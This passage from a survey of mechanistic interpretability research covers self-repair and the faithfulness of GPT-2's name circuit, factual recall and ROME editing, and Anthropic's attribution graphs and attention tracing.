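Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later studied self-repair more systematically and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. Instead of deleting a component, they vary its activity between its value on one input and its value on a matched input with the opposite answer. They call the setting the dose, λ. It is +1 when the component runs normally, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when it has the opposite input's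 value. They claim that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the normal network and +1 at the midpoint. It follows the same rule in both cases, and the ablation has only reduced the signal it was opposing. Someone who compared only these two results might wrongly conclude that the component had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it to repair the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ counterweights.

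They tested the idea mainly on true-or-false questions in four larger language models. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small, their method could reach ten heads of the name circuit. Seven of them followed the rule, all as counterweights.

This fits what McDougall and colleagues found, because a head would have a negative slope if its attention to "Mary" fell as the name movers copied that name more strongly. It also makes it doubtful that backup heads become active only when other heads are damaged. But the line is a phenomenal model, like Hodgkin and Huxley's equation for potassium conductance. It describes how much a head's contribution changes without identifying the signal that changes it. The connection strengths roughly predict which slopes will be large, so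 they may be a good place to look for that signal.

### What passes between the heads

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals. A token signal makes them avoid the name "John", and a position signal makes them avoid the place where the first "John" stands. To separate the two, the team replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the network now preferred "John". Reversing only the token signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. These results roughly follow

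logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p and t are 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

But "position signal" was partly a filler term, because a word's position can mean several things. Adding text to the start of the sentence made no difference, so the signal is not a count from the beginning. The team expected it to be the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of it more simply, as a signal for which name not to attend to, the first or the second.

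Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a component's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used them to trace the circuit on two sentences, beginning "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary". The results closely matched the circuit of heads, but showed small differences between the two orders, which earlier work had treated alike. Also in 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found features that respond to a repeated name depending on whether its earlier mention followed "and". This suggests that the position signal depends at least partly on a particular word rather than on distance.

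*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines the activity at the second "John" and at the final word in GPT-2 small and five other models, and isolates the part that determines which name the model predicts. This part has between 7 and 21 dimensions, whereas GPT-2 small's vectors have 768. The result narrows the search for the signals but does not show what each dimension means.

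### What the faithfulness score measures

The figure of 87 per cent depends on how the circuit is tested, so it can't simply be read as the share of the mechanism that the circuit contains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit using other reasonable methods and got scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent. A score below 0 means that the circuit prefers the wrong name, and a score above 100 means that it prefers the right name more strongly than the full network does.

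They varied whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, whether they did so at every word or only at those the circuit specifies, and what activity replaced the original. Substituting activity from a single other sentence (resample ablation) gave lower scores than substituting an average. Ablating connections at the specified words best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, and it gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

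Even the method of averaging changes the score. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (200 + 80)/2 = 140 per cent. The original study divided the averages, which lets large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

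Part of the problem is that the circuit has to do different things under different ablations. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known instructions, so it was already clear how they worked. In one of them, a connection carries information about word positions that is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its activity is set to zero, which destroys this information, but not if the activity is replaced with that from another input, which leaves the information intact.

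The same applies to the name task. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the 87 per cent measures only how well the heads choose between two names when the rest of the network already favours a name. It is reasonable to explain that choice, but the score cannot show that the circuit is nearly complete or that 13 per cent of the mechanism is missing. The challenge also does not show that the description of the heads is wrong, because much of the evidence for what the name movers and S-inhibition heads do comes from their attention and from experiments on particular signals, not from the overall score.

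*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives another example of how much the score can vary. When it replaced the activity of all other heads with their activity on corrupted sentences, the same circuit reached a logit difference of 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the full network. Under this ablation, the circuit did the task better than the full network, so it did not match the performance it was meant to explain.

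### The network's mistakes

If a circuit explains how a network chooses a name, it should also choose the wrong name when the network does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Under mean ablation, the original circuit scored 95.6 per cent for faithfulness and agreed with the network on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the network got right. But it reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the network's errors and gave the correct name in the other cases. Because GPT-2 small is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, these disagreements hardly affect the average.

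The team then searched 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each a single head at one kind of position in the sentence. They selected 63 and tested them on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the network got wrong. The additions raised the share of the network's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of matching size did worse. In one sentence, restoring a computation that the original circuit lacks changed the attention of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit's output then changed from "Sara" to "Courtney", matching the network's.

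This is better evidence of missing parts than a low faithfulness score, because it also shows where some of them are. The original 26-head circuit seems to explain how the network gets the right answer, but to leave out influences from the rest of the sentence that sometimes cause errors.

A circuit also depends on the sentences researchers use to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used automated methods to find circuits for the name task in larger models and tested them on other kinds of sentence. In one set of results, a circuit found with sentences like "Mary and John … John gave" scored 0.87 on such sentences, but only 0.54 when "John" came first. A circuit found with "John" first scored at least 0.93 on both orders. The search with the first set of sentences apparently missed something the model needs for the other order.

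### Agents that explain components

Automated methods can now locate circuits, but people still do most of the explaining of what each component does. Researchers have begun to give this job to agents, programs in which a language model plans experiments, writes the code and interprets the results. The name circuit is an obvious test for these agents, but their language models may have been trained on descriptions of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit by referring to published work. The answer is mostly right, but it attributes the research to the wrong organisation and describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the score of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found instead that these heads redirect the name movers' attention.

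Khan, Kohli and colleagues therefore left the name task out of their test in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). They used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, with 163 components whose roles they could look up. They gave a language model agent a circuit that researchers had already located. For each component, the agent made observations, proposed a role and tested the proposal by ablation or patching, with up to three attempts.

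The best of four language models chose the correct role label from five options for 79 per cent of the components. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44 per cent. The model that was best at describing the whole task did so correctly for 83 per cent of the circuits. Detailed descriptions of components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The agents usually proposed sensible roles but often failed to test them properly. For example, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded.

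Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model, uses to add three numbers. Human judges accepted eight of the descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, six from GPT-5.4 and one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it. Gemini had been the best model at describing whole tasks in the small transformers, but that success did not carry over to Llama.

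On 31 of the small circuits, the team compared their agent with Claude Code, a general programming agent that was free to choose its own method. The two agents identified the task equally often, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and worked out the task from example inputs and outputs. An agent can therefore correctly describe what a circuit does without learning anything about how the circuit does it.

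## Factual recall: a gap that has resisted filling

When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, the answer is already in the sentence. But a language model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has to supply "Paris", which is not in its input, so the association must come from connection strengths set in training. Researchers have worked out which parts of a network matter for this and roughly in what order they act, but not how those parts get from a name to a fact about the thing named.

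### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. In the first, the network reads the normal sentence and the researchers record all its activity. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", and the network usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the recorded activity at one position and layer. If h is the restored activity, its effect is

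effect = P(answer, with noise and h restored) − P(answer, with noise)

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token, the first position where the network has received the whole name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLP layers' contributions there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention layers.

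The team then repeated the test while holding the MLP layers at that position to their noisy activity. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers had little effect, but restoring one higher up worked almost as well as before. The answer therefore depended on something the MLP layers in between did to the name. Meng and colleagues proposed that these middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

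To test this, they tried to change individual facts. An MLP layer contains two matrices, and they treated the second, W, as a memory that returns a stored value when multiplied by a key. The key k is the layer's internal activity on the subject's last token. The value is a vector that leads the rest of the network to the answer. If k has length 1, one can replace the value with a new one, v′, by setting

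W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ

so that W′k = v′. The output for another key q changes by (k·q) times the full change. A key at right angles to k is unaffected, while one with k·q = 0.2 receives a fifth of the change. Real keys overlap, so the team's method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adjusts the formula to disturb other memories as little as possible.

After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. The edits worked best at the subject's last token and in roughly the layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood "not only where factual associations are stored, but also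 how".

The claim about "how" goes too far. ROME finds v′ by searching for a vector that makes the network give the new answer. It can therefore succeed without anyone knowing how the layer produced the old answer.

### Enrich, pass on, extract

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) asked how the fact reaches the end of the sentence. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject, a few layers at a time. This cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent when they did it in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45 per cent in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore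 seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

They next converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for words, as the network does after its final layer. For "Iron Man" the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Excluding common words, close to half of the top 50 words in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early MLP layers cut this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30 per cent.

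In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position had the model's answer as its top word for 68.2 per cent of the sentences. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps: early MLP layers add many attributes to the subject's vector, the relation passes to the last position, and attention heads there extract the attribute that matches the relation.

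This account places much of the processing in earlier MLP layers than Meng's group had stressed, and some of the storage in attention heads. In about 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's own connection strengths already linked the subject to the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, complicated the third step further by finding several independent mechanisms that each raise the right answer's score. Some heads extract an athlete's sport even when the sentence calls for a different fact, so extraction does not always depend on the relation.

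### What "store" stands for

In both accounts, the MLP layers "store" facts or "look them up". Craver tests whether a term is filler by asking the people who use it to be more specific. Meng's group could answer that the layer multiplies a key by a matrix to get a value, which sounds like a part and an activity that the field understands.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this answer explains much. Any multiplication of a vector by a matrix can be read as comparing the input with a set of patterns or, with the same arithmetic, as retrieving stored vectors and scaling them by the input. The second reading fits a layer that detects circles in images as well as it fits one that supplies Michael Jordan's sport, so being able to describe an MLP layer as a memory is not a discovery about language models.

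Beckmann suggests a measurement that might separate recall from the combining of features. For each output feature, it divides the largest connection strength by the sum of them all:

ratio = max |wᵢ| / Σ |wᵢ|

The ratio is 0.1 if ten inputs contribute equally, and close to 1 if one input contributes nearly everything, as "Michael Jordan" might for "plays basketball". If the ratios in a trained network fell into two clear groups, "recall" would name a distinct kind of operation. Beckmann leaves this proposal for others to test, which requires finding the network's features first.

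"Enrich" is no more specific than "store". It describes the result, a vector containing more attributes than before, but not how the layers get from "Eiffel" and "Tower" to Paris. By Craver's standard, both words are harmless as long as the researchers who use them treat the step as still unexplained, and one group soon did.

### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup unit by unit. Neel Nanda had also led the study of addition modulo 113. The team gave the language model Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

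The researchers first reduced the model to the parts the task needed. For an athlete with a two-token name, attention in the first two layers adds the first name to the surname's position. Five MLP layers then turn the sum into a vector from which a linear function can recover the sport. This reduced network was right 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of names, which narrowed the gap to how those five layers produce the vector.

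The five layers cannot treat the two names separately. If their output f were just a sum of a first-name part and a surname part, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Both real players play basketball, so the network would have to class at least one of the imaginary ones as a basketball player too. To avoid this error, it needs something that responds to the combination of first name and surname. A single unit can do this by computing ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

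Google DeepMind's third post on the project describes how the team tested two hypotheses. Under the simpler one, many units each detect combinations of this kind, work independently and supply every known fact about the person. Three predictions failed:

- The five layers should not depend on one another, but cutting the connections between them damaged the answers.
- The same units should matter for every fact about a person. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, however, the units that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
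- The units that feed the answer directly should detect the combination themselves. For the median unit, only about 23 per cent of its response to the combination arose in the unit, and the rest came from earlier layers.

In the second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", early layers scramble each full name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one with the same surname, and later layers match the code to a sport. The MLP layers produced larger outputs for real athletes than for invented names, whereas pure scrambling would treat both alike. The team could also read the sport more accurately after each layer, whereas pure scrambling would keep it unreadable until the lookup. A weaker version, in which early layers mostly scramble but also add some information about the sport, fits the results, but it rules out so few results that the team found it very hard to refute.

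They did find one unit with a partly clear role. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activity with its average value raised the network's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responds to the word "External" in "External links", and the rest of the computation was spread over many units.

Nanda and colleagues stopped after six or seven months of full-time work. They argued that there may be little more to find, because facts like these follow no rule. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out George Brett's sport. In the modular addition network, by contrast, all the units followed the same pattern, so one integral could replace a whole layer. For factual recall, they therefore recommended treating the early MLP layers as a black box and studying what their outputs represent and how later layers use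 them. In the mechanists' terms, they proposed that explanations of recall bottom out at a lookup table.

That is reasonable advice about where to spend effort, but it is weaker as a claim about the network. The team acknowledged that facts without a pattern could still have an orderly mechanism, such as one unit per athlete. They also had 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 units, which left many explanations open. Better evidence for their pessimism comes from toy networks that they trained to memorise random labels. They knew all the data for these networks and still found them no easier to interpret. Even so, they did not claim to have ruled out an explanation.

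### Editing a fact where it is not

Localisation is more credible when independent methods identify the same part. Meng's group had used editing as a second method to confirm tracing, but they compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

If tracing shows where the network stores a fact, ROME should work best on facts that tracing locates in the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

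Part of the reason may be that ROME hardly ever fails. On a scale where 100 per cent is the largest possible change, its edits averaged above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with other editing methods, for which the choice of layer explained much less of the variation.

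They also made the editing task more like tracing. One version required them to erase the fact, another to strengthen it, and a third to make the network give the right answer despite the noise that tracing adds. Tracing helped most in the third, but it explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance in any version, with any method.

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a run of the network carries information about the fact, while editing shows where one can intervene to change the answer, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Because each layer adds to the same vector, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng similarly conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, which would also explain why edits succeed in so many places.

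The result undermines the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit succeeds in changing it. Changing a layer can change the answer even if the network stores the original fact elsewhere, so ROME's success is not evidence that Meng's group had found the fact, let alone how the layer stores it. The result doesn't affect the evidence from tracing, but that evidence concerns where information is present, and a vector can contain information that earlier layers put there.

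### The lookup in 2026

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a name for the model to recall a fact about it. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vector through only some of the layers and supplied the other layers with activity from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the skipped layers.

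A single layer was usually not enough. The shortest routes they found averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector as a step. The "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than LLaMA, since 79 per cent of Qwen's routes skipped at least one layer, compared with 33 per cent of LLaMA's. For about four facts in five, the team also found a second, longer route through deeper layers. They do not know whether the models use these second routes in normal operation.

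Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation of Hase's result. If a name has to go through several transformations, an edit can succeed by interfering with any of them, wherever the fact is stored. They call the view that particular MLP layers hold particular facts "simplistic and misleading", and consider storage and retrieval far from well understood. Their method identifies layers, so it could not show what the units in a layer do.

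Researchers can explain the lookup in networks that they design. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP layer can store any set of facts if it has three units for every pair of subject and answer. This is a how-possibly model. It would need 13,500 units to store which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays, and a single MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B has fewer than that. A trained network presumably packs its facts more tightly, but nobody has explained how.

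*FactorEngram* (2026) builds a memory table into the language model. An addressing function turns the last few tokens into the number of a table entry, and the model adds that entry's contents to its computation. The designers can say exactly how this step happens, so "look up" is no longer a filler term for it in such a model. But training still determines what the entries contain, and the design does not show how an ordinary MLP layer recalls facts, so the gap that Nanda's team left in 2023 remains open for ordinary language models.

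### Using the sketch anyway

Much research builds on this unfinished account. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out that four editing methods, ROME and its successors MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, rely on assumptions about how models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. This was possible because ROME can treat any matrix as a memory, but that flexibility also makes interpreting a matrix as a memory uninformative as an explanation.

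Tracing mainly helped model editors choose which token position to edit. Hase and colleagues grant that it revealed the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. Tracing did not help editors choose a layer for a particular fact.

The edits are also narrower than a change of belief would be. Meng's group had noted that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the reversed sentence, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited sentence. It also reported that many individual traces lack the pattern seen in the averages.

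The sketch has been more useful for finding out what a model has learned about a person or thing. Because attributes collect at the name's last token, researchers know where to read them. In 2024 Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva used the vector there to estimate, before a model generates a word, how much it knows about someone. Their method works without an explanation of the lookup, which supports the advice to study the lookup's output.

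The sketch is less reliable on how a model recognises the name. The model may first identify the person and then retrieve the facts, as in Beckmann's idealised example, where "Michael" and "Jordan" combine into a "Michael Jordan" feature that triggers "plays basketball". Hochman and colleagues looked for a separate identification step by copying the name's vector into another prompt and checking whether the model could write out the full name. Along the main routes, they found one for only 12.9 per cent of names in LLaMA and 9.1 per cent in Qwen. The models may retrieve facts without this step, or they may represent identity in a form that this method cannot detect.

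## Attribution graphs: gaps drawn into the diagram

Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to explain, unit by unit, how a network gets from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a diagram, called an attribution graph, of another language model completing the same sentence. The graph shows features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activating features for basketball, while features for "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general. It does not explain the lookup, because the researchers grouped all the features that respond to the name into one box, including some that also respond to unrelated things. But they can draw an attribution graph for almost any prompt, and it includes nodes for some of what they cannot explain.

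### A substitute for the MLP layers

A single unit in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of units is hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder, a separate network trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The transcoder has far more units than the original layers, but training penalises it for using many at once. Its units are the features in the graph, and people can more often tell what each one responds to.

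If x is the vector entering a layer, the features' activity there is

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. In Anthropic's version, a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The transcoder's estimate ŷ of a layer's output is the sum of the contributions from all features up to that layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Another, for an 18-layer research model, had 10 million features, with 88 active.

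The substitute is not accurate enough to replace the network on its own. In the research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of a set of fairly hard test prompts, which the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore measure the error, y − ŷ, at every layer and position and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. This corrected copy gives exactly the original's output for that prompt.

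Fixing these quantities makes the influence of one feature on another a simple product. If a source feature has activity a and its connection to a target has strength w, the edge between them in the graph is

edge = a × w

and the target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose two features with activities 2 and 0.5 connect to a target with strengths 0.6 and −0.4, and an error contributes 0.3. The target's input is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.3, and nobody can say where the last 0.3 came from. The graph shows that part as an error node, which has edges leading out but none leading in.

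Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They could interpret the features with unusual precision because there are only 10,000 addition problems using two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and they could record which of these problems activate each feature.

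The graph contains several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination of digits, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Less precise paths lead from the rough size of each number to features for a sum of about 92. Near the end of the network, the paths combine to activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers "95", the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

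The network needs something like the feature for "6 and 9" for the same reason that the network recalling athletes' sports could not treat first names and surnames separately. A feature that only added up separate contributions from the two digits could not respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The intermediate features avoid this by working as a lookup table for pairs of digits.

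To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model and measured the effects downstream. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the features for a sum of about 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the numbers' rough sizes suppressed the path for the size of the sum but not the last-digit path. Reversing the "6 and 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

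These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence for the details. If 98 comes from adding 9 to itself, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments also held attention fixed, which almost guarantees that a feature will affect the features it connects to directly. Only effects two or more steps away, such as the change in the answer, really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually changed several features at once and reported the layers where the effect was largest.

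Earlier research by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues supports the overall picture. They studied the units of language models directly, without a transcoder, and concluded that the models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that together favour the right answer. The graph also shows how such rules connect.

### Error nodes and unexplained attention

The largest transcoders had a reconstruction error, relative to the size of the original outputs, of about 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effect on a graph can be larger because errors enter at every step. If a fifth of the influence at each step came from error nodes, researchers could trace only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the influence back through two steps.

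Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and other known sources instead of error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output they can trace back to the words of the prompt. One graph they offer as representative, for a sentence about interviewing patent examiners by telephone, scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

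Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku still refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

Error nodes resemble the question marks in biologists' diagrams of the circadian clock, but a program calculates them, so nobody has to notice the gap first. They also have a size and a position. However, they don't show what kind of thing is missing, whereas a biologist who wrote a question mark beside "transcription" had at least narrowed down the possibilities.

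The gap around attention is harder to see because nothing on the graph's edges marks it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer because an attention head moved the name there. But the method treats attention patterns as fixed, so the graph does not show why the head attended to "Sally" and not another word. Researchers had used induction heads to explain this kind of copying years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards here.

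The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what suppressed those features. The researchers found the inactive features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

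The Anthropic team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The team mostly published cases in which the unexplained attention did not matter much, so the published graphs look more complete than typical ones.

### Why a head attends to one word

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap around attention. A head gives each earlier word a score, which depends on the vector x at the current word and the vector z at the earlier one:

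score = xᵀ W z

W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If each word's vector is a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives a separate term for every pair of features, one from each word. The largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the head's attention. The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so that readers know which heads to examine.

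For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the important heads attend to names in general and especially to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of where these heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. This required intervening on between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. When the researchers held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, presumably because other heads otherwise compensate, as in GPT-2's name circuit.

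The method also corrected a guess about how the model checks facts, such as whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. They found no clear sign that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares, as had been guessed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones at the point where these heads read the colour changed the model's answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help the model check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

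The new method explains the scores but not the whole attention pattern, because a head's attention to each word also depends on the other words' scores. It equals e^score for that word divided by the sum of e^score over all the words. If one word scores 3 and the only other word scores 1, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the other word's score rises to 3, the first word's share falls to 50 per cent, although its own score hasn't changed. Researchers still have to look by hand for the features that lowered the other words' scores.

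Error nodes also remain. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the old graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the letter B beside 1945. The new one shows heads attending to features for "correct answer" on 1945, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing where the "correct answer" features came from. To follow attention, they had also replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders for the vectors between layers, which made the steps through the MLP layers harder to interpret because they no longer reduce to simple products.

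Other researchers have since tried to measure what such accounts of attention omit. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's attention scores into a part contributed by features the method identifies and a remainder. The remainder measures how much of the scores is unexplained, roughly as error nodes do for MLP layers.

### Deciding where to break a line

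In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (October 2025) applied both methods to a task that Claude 3.5 Haiku does well, predicting where each line will end in text with a limited line width. The model's input doesn't include the length of a word or a line. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit in the remaining eight, and the model starts a new line.

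The attribution graph outlined the procedure. Features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current one activate features for the distance to the limit. These combine with features for the planned next word to predict a line break. The analysis of attention then showed how the model compares the two lengths. Certain heads attend from the current word back to the previous line break, most strongly when the current line is slightly shorter than the previous one.

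Ten features represent the character count. Each responds to a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and neighbouring ranges overlap. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for every count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. The ten features are points along this curve. The heads that compare lengths rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them.

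The team tested this account's predictions. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also found that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which in records of code changes marks a place where a line count might start. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary sentence diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones also resembled computer code.

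The study therefore filled the gap around attention for one task, but it did not address the error nodes or explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words that span several tokens. It also revealed a gap that no node had marked. The graph was correct in what it showed, but it broke one curve into many features and edges. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", the extra effort of understanding something in a needlessly complicated way.

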